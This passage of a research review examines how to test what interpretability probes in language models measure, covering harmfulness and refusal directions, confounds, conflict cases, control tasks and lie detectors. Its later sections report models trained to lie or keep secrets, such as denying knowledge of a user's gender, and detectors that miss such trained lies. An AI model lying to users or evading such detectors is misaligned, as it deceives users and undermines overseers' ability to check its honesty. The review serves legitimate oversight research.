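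In a partial replication, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in the first test but none in a later one that compared it with steering of the same size in random directions. The causal evidence is therefore weaker than the clustering evidence, at least in Llama.

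Results that don't involve steering also support the separation. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, a classifier based on that signal was 75% accurate on one set of harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.982 for probes fitted on 12 small models, four of which were public variants that no longer refuse. The variants' scores were within 0.003 of those for the ordinary chat versions.

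The concept of harmfulness also seems to form before the refusal behaviour. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions from late in pretraining could steer the finished chat model, but only modestly. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found that the nearest equivalent of a refusal direction in the OLMo-3 base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction.

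### What else "harmful" could mean

A harmfulness direction that is distinct from refusal may still track some other feature of the prompts, such as punctuation. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every prompt in the main harmful set ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless ones did. Punctuation alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before fitting any probe.

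Phrasing is a harder confound to remove. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the prompts to change their structure, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% as harmless. The classifiers had evidently learned how harmful requests in the data were phrased.

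Wang and colleagues also report false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Llorente-Saguer's probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones from the same test set with average AUROCs of at least 0.975. The studies used different models, layers and classifiers. Their results need not conflict, because alarming words could raise the scores of harmless prompts above a fixed threshold but still leave them below the scores of most harmful prompts.

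The conflict cases used by Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that the harmfulness direction does not only detect alarming words. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain such words, so a direction that only detected them should have grouped these requests with the harmful ones. At the end of the instruction, they were closer to the other harmless requests.

The names "harm direction" and "refusal direction" are partly a matter of convention. Llorente-Saguer notes that a refusal direction is usually computed as the same difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the last token of the chat prompt. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens of the request instead gave a direction about 73 degrees away at the same layer. Yet each direction had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the activations used to compute the other.

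### Why ethics is harder

The work on harmfulness had several advantages. A reply shows whether the model refused, so researchers can label the behaviour without deciding whether the request was harmful. People agree that clear examples, such as requests about bombs and cakes, are harmful or harmless. Models also refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones, which gives researchers both kinds of case where harmfulness and refusal conflict. Researchers can also word a question so that a model that perceives harm should answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

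Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement by fitting one direction to refused and answered requests, and another to activations preceding approving and disapproving verdicts. At the token before the reply, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson calls this active separation, but activations at that token vary in so few dimensions that unrelated directions often have similarities at least as large.

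The effects on behaviour are more informative and differ between the models. Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo's accuracy on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama it lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Removing one direction can therefore affect behaviour linked to another, even when the two are almost perpendicular. A conflict case that separates ethics from refusal in one model may not do so in another.

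Reblitz-Richardson also describes a "moral subspace" that forms during pretraining and takes it as evidence of moral comprehension. Its defining directions contrast moral texts with neutral ones, so the subspace may represent whether a text is about morality. Showing that it represents right and wrong would require texts on the same moral topic with opposite verdicts.

No such remedy exists for social approval. Researchers could survey several populations that disagree about an act and test whose views an ethics score follows. A close match with one population would make "what these people approve of" a well-supported label. If the score matched none of them, it might reflect a better moral view than any of theirs or a worse one, and researchers would need a moral argument to decide which.

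## How to test what a direction measures

A researcher who wants to call a direction "factuality" can test the name before relying on it. The same procedure works for ethics or harmfulness, as long as the researcher can label examples of each property:

1. State the property the score should follow and list its rivals.
2. Count how often their labels agree in the fitting data.
3. Build cases in which each pair of labels disagrees.
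4. Fit the probe on data that include such disagreements.
5. Freeze the probe, including its layer, sign and threshold.
6. Score the conflict cases separately.
7. Vary the prompt, the layer and the token.
8. Compare the result with simple baselines.
9. State the contexts in which the label has passed.

### Rivals and how often they agree

The first step includes deciding how the probe should score a false answer that the model believes. It also helps to decide in advance what would count against the label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test from psychology in which a measure of one construct must predict outcomes related to that construct better than outcomes related to a rival. A depression questionnaire fails this test if it predicts anxiety as well as it predicts depression.

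Each rival explanation then needs its own labels. Suppose that, in 1,000 fitting examples, the prescribed answer always matches the truth and the model's own answer matches it in 930. None of the examples separates truth from the prescribed answer, and only 70 separate truth from the model's own answer.

Agreement can cause trouble without being complete. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, fitted probes for whether restaurant reviews praise the service, using reviews in which the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service 90% of the time. Klein then compared test reviews with versions in which people had rewritten only the remarks about food, and measured

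sensitivity = average change in score / average score gap between good and bad service

with the gap taken from reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the food remarks moves the "service" score as far as changing the verdict on the service. In Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes had AUROCs statistically equivalent to the best one, yet their sensitivities ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. In balanced fitting data, where the opinions were unrelated, the sensitivities of the near-best probes fell to between 0.02 and 0.28. AUROC was no guide to which probes were cleaner. Across Klein's datasets, its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

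A researcher can measure the same sensitivity for a factuality probe by keeping the question and reply fixed and changing only whether the prompt calls for a true or a false answer. In the two-coordinate toy model, this sensitivity is β²/α², and the probe ranks conflict cases backwards if and only if it exceeds 1. The researcher can also check the effect of rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. In Klein's equivalent check, replacing neutral words with synonyms barely changed the scores.

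### Conflict cases for several rivals at once

Three kinds of conflict case are enough to separate truth, the prescribed answer, the emitted answer and the default belief from one another. For each of these properties, the table gives the AUROC with which a probe that tracks it perfectly would distinguish true replies from false ones, when both replies to every question are scored.

| Kind of question | Truth | Prescribed answer | Emitted answer | Default belief |
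|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, and the model is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model told to answer falsely, and it obeys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model told to answer falsely, but it tells the truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, but the model is confidently wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No two columns are the same, so the pattern of scores shows which of these four properties a probe follows, if it follows one of them. The researcher can produce the second kind of question with an instruction alone, but has to run the model to find the last two kinds. The questions on which the model disobeys or errs may also be unusual in other ways. Lu's four cells and the tests by von Klinski and colleagues provide designs for testing self-judgement, likelihood and compliance.

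### Fitting and freezing the probe

Fitting on conflict cases fixed the probes in the secret-bit game, but the researcher should keep at least one kind of conflict case out of the fitting data and use it for testing. If a probe was fitted on true answers that went against instructions, correctly classifying more of them is only weak evidence that it measures truth.

Balanced data may also leave a probe partly dependent on a rival property, because the model can represent the two properties along overlapping directions. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83. This overlap roughly predicted how sensitive a difference-of-means probe remained to food after a balanced fit. Removing the rival property's direction before fitting can reduce this dependence. In a probe that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', it cut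 the sensitivity to the person's gender from 0.22 to 0.07 at an equivalent AUROC.

Choosing the layer, sign and threshold is part of fitting, so researchers should make these choices on different conflict cases from those used in the final test. Klein found that choosing the probe with the best AUROC on conflict cases set aside for development reduced sensitivity wherever the usual choice was sensitive. Ordinary AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average.

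### Why the overall score is not enough

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items. The model's behaviour agrees with the truth on 950 of them, and the other 50 are conflict cases. One probe tracks behaviour perfectly, and a second tracks truth with a 5% random error.

| Probe | Correct on 950 aligned items | Correct on 50 conflict cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks behaviour perfectly | 100% | 0% | 95% |
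| Tracks truth with 5% error | about 95% | about 95% | about 95% |

Conflict cases hardly affect overall accuracy when they make up only 5% of the items. Overall accuracy is then 0.95a + 0.05c, where a is the accuracy on aligned items and c is the accuracy on conflict cases. AUROC does not help here, because both probes have an AUROC of about 0.95 if each gives only two possible scores and the classes are balanced.

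Comparing how accurately each probe predicts truth and behaviour separates the two probes. The behaviour probe predicts behaviour 100% of the time and truth 95% of the time. The truth probe predicts truth about 95% of the time and behaviour about 90.5%. A probe's accuracy for truth minus its accuracy for behaviour is 0.05(2c − 1), where c is its accuracy for truth on the conflict cases. This difference depends only on the conflict cases, so another 10,000 aligned items would add nothing to the comparison.

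Fifty cases are plenty to distinguish an accuracy of 0% from one of 95%. If a probe gets none of the 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0% to about 7%. If it gets 47 right, the interval runs from about 83% to 99%. But 50 cases are too few for finer comparisons. A probe that gets 45 right could have a true accuracy from about 78% to 97%, so it might be nearly as good as the truth probe or considerably worse. Estimating an accuracy of 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 cases.

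These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 50 cases come from five prompts with ten questions each, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of cases is then

50 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 9

and the intervals become much wider.

The researcher should still report the aligned score. As Klein points out, a score that follows the rival with its sign reversed also ranks conflict cases perfectly, but it would get every aligned item wrong.

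### Varying the prompt, layer and token

Noël's study of evaluation awareness shows why a direction needs to be tested with new prompts as well as new questions. Noël scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 with directions from 36 pairs of wordings. The score rose with model size for one pair (a correlation of 0.94 with log parameter count) and fell for another (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

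Noël also estimated a reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if the scores ranked the models the same way regardless of the prompt and test items. For one pair of wordings it was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A comparison of truth probes might be more reliable, but a researcher would have to use several wordings to find out.

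Published descriptions of these probes don't specify which layers to include or which tokens to drop before averaging. The choice among 12 versions that fitted the descriptions explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single factor. Researchers should therefore specify these details and report the scores at every layer, since a probe can reverse between layers.

### Control tasks and other baselines

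A probe can reach a high accuracy by memorising its fitting data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared each probe with one fitted to meaningless labels. Their main task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

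selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe could have learned nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, because a linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first but more selective (31.4). On an untrained version of ELMo, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6.

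For statements about cities, a similar control could assign a random label to each country. High selectivity would show that the probe does more than memorise names, but not that it measures truth. If truth and the prescribed answer agree throughout the data, a probe for either has the same selectivity.

Another control design avoids this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

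A researcher could also shuffle truth labels only among examples with the same prescribed answer. In fully aliased data, all the examples in each group have the same truth label, so shuffling changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. This is the right result, because such data cannot show whether a probe measures truth rather than the prescribed answer.

Other useful baselines are a classifier that uses only the words, the model's answer probabilities, and the model's reply when asked directly. If any of these does as well as the probe on the conflict cases, the probe's score is weak evidence for an internal representation of truth.

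### Validity criteria and statements without a truth value

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected five criteria from earlier work:

- **Correlation:** the probe is accurate on new statements from the same source.
- **Generalisation:** it is accurate on other topics and wordings.
- **Selectivity:** it abstains on statements that are neither true nor false. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different quantity.)
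- **Manipulation:** moving activations along the direction changes the model's output predictably.
- **Locality:** the change affects words that bear on the truth of the statement and leaves unrelated words mostly alone.

One study tested whether probes abstain on statements about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model cannot have learned whether such a statement is true. The study used known true and false statements to set a range of scores for each label, wide enough that a statement's score falls in the range for its correct label at least 90% of the time. A probe abstains if a score falls in neither range or in both. Across 16 models, probes fitted only on true and false statements often labelled the invented ones confidently as true or false.

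Such a probe might still rank real statements by truth, but it cannot show whether the model represents a given statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method, which has a third label for "neither", did better, but the data used to fit it included other invented statements, so it may partly be detecting unfamiliar names.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with statements from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one of these two groups as true and refitted the probe. Relabelling the invented statements reversed up to 40% of the probe's truth judgements, compared with at most 8.2% for the fictional ones. Dies and colleagues attribute the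 difference to familiarity. The largest effect was on word definitions, where they also relabelled more invented statements (3,500) than fictional ones (2,448), which may explain part of the effect.

The five criteria are useful, but a direction for the expected answer could meet most of them, because none requires a case where the true and expected answers differ. Even the locality test would not detect such a direction, since Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the correct ending of each statement with random words, and the correct ending is also the expected one.

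### Models whose beliefs researchers checked first

Researchers who test a direction on cases where a model's answer conflicts with its belief need evidence of what the model believes. A model trained to call the sky green might still believe it is blue, might now believe it is green, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. *Did you lie?* reviews seven families of openly available models trained to keep secrets or behave deceptively, and finds limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say.

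The researchers therefore trained the 13 models mentioned earlier, using two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these models assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in tasks that included no question about it. For example, translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French requires a masculine or feminine verb form. In such tasks, the models acted on the gender they were trained to assume in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other.

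The table shows median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
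| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated them. Training may not have caused the drop for the first and third detectors, because they also did badly when the researchers used a system prompt to produce the gender secret in an untrained model. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so its decline is more likely due to training.

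Checking beliefs in this way is partly circular, as *Did you lie?* acknowledges. Researchers can prove that a model is lying only if some method already reveals the lie, so the test set leaves out lies that no available method can detect. A language model that read the written reasoning scored a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that show up in that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of the models trained to lie and applied the same kind of filter, so their comparison has the same bias.

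Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), is another collection that compares a model's statements with beliefs established separately. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the Liars' Bench datasets in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The middle columns below give the AUROC of a logistic-regression probe fitted on other data, at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The last column gives the AUROC range for new probes fitted on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

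| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Probes fitted on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In the last row, the transferred probe usually ranks false denials of knowledge as more honest than truthful admissions. It might be responding to whether the reply is appropriate, since a well-behaved assistant declines to help with hazardous tasks, but the experiment does not test this. The new probes can recover the labels within each dataset, but they use activations from a follow-up question and could rely on cues peculiar to that dataset.

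### Why good conflict cases are scarce

Researchers need cases in which a model believes one thing and says another for its own reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have too few cases they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, which means trying to create a false belief to achieve something, but several of their objections also apply to plain falsehoods.

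A model may make a false statement by reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A false statement may also be part of a fiction. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, a guard has to reassure the US President about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the guard's lie with stage directions about posture and tone of voice, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

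Prompts can also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But in the MASK scenarios, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always got it to change its answer. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally gives a different name might be mislabelling a sincere answer.

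Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage. Labels from written reasoning miss any deception the model does not write down. If researchers fine-tune a belief into a model, they still have to check whether the model holds it. Agents that act in the world could provide better evidence, because their actions may contradict what they say, but real incidents often have several explanations. Finally, detectors fitted on simple lies might generalise. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but point out that nobody can confirm it without the missing cases.

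Most available conflict cases come from instructions, and instructed falsehoods may differ from those a model chooses to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a model's spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly. Probes fitted on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than probes fitted on spontaneous cases, and they did no better than chance at telling fabrication, omission and honesty apart. This asymmetry could arise because an instruction gives a probe something to detect besides the falsehood. Researchers who have any chosen falsehoods should therefore at least test on them.

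### Reporting the range of the label

A probe can pass every test on the list and still track a rival property that nobody thought to include. Klein therefore treats passing such tests as necessary evidence for a label, but not as proof of construct validity. For example, one probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests and then failed on characters who deny facts. Each new kind of conflict case rules out some rival properties, but not all of them.

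*The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which covers text-based measures in social science, includes a checklist for reporting how thoroughly a measure has been tested. Discriminant validity is rated "yes" only if researchers have tested the measure against nuisance factors and shown that it is distinct from them, "partial" if they discuss possible confounders without adequate formal tests, and "no" if they don't discuss them. A researcher could give a probe a separate rating for each rival explanation of what its direction measures.

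The direction's name should then come with the model, layer, token, type of question and prompts on which the direction passed, along with any known failures. For the refitted probe of Lampinen and colleagues, this would be "ranks factual yes/no answers above non-factual ones in Gemma 3 27B, at the answer token. Works for general questions in an empty context, under an opposite-day prompt and after two long conversations, but not for questions about the topics of those conversations".
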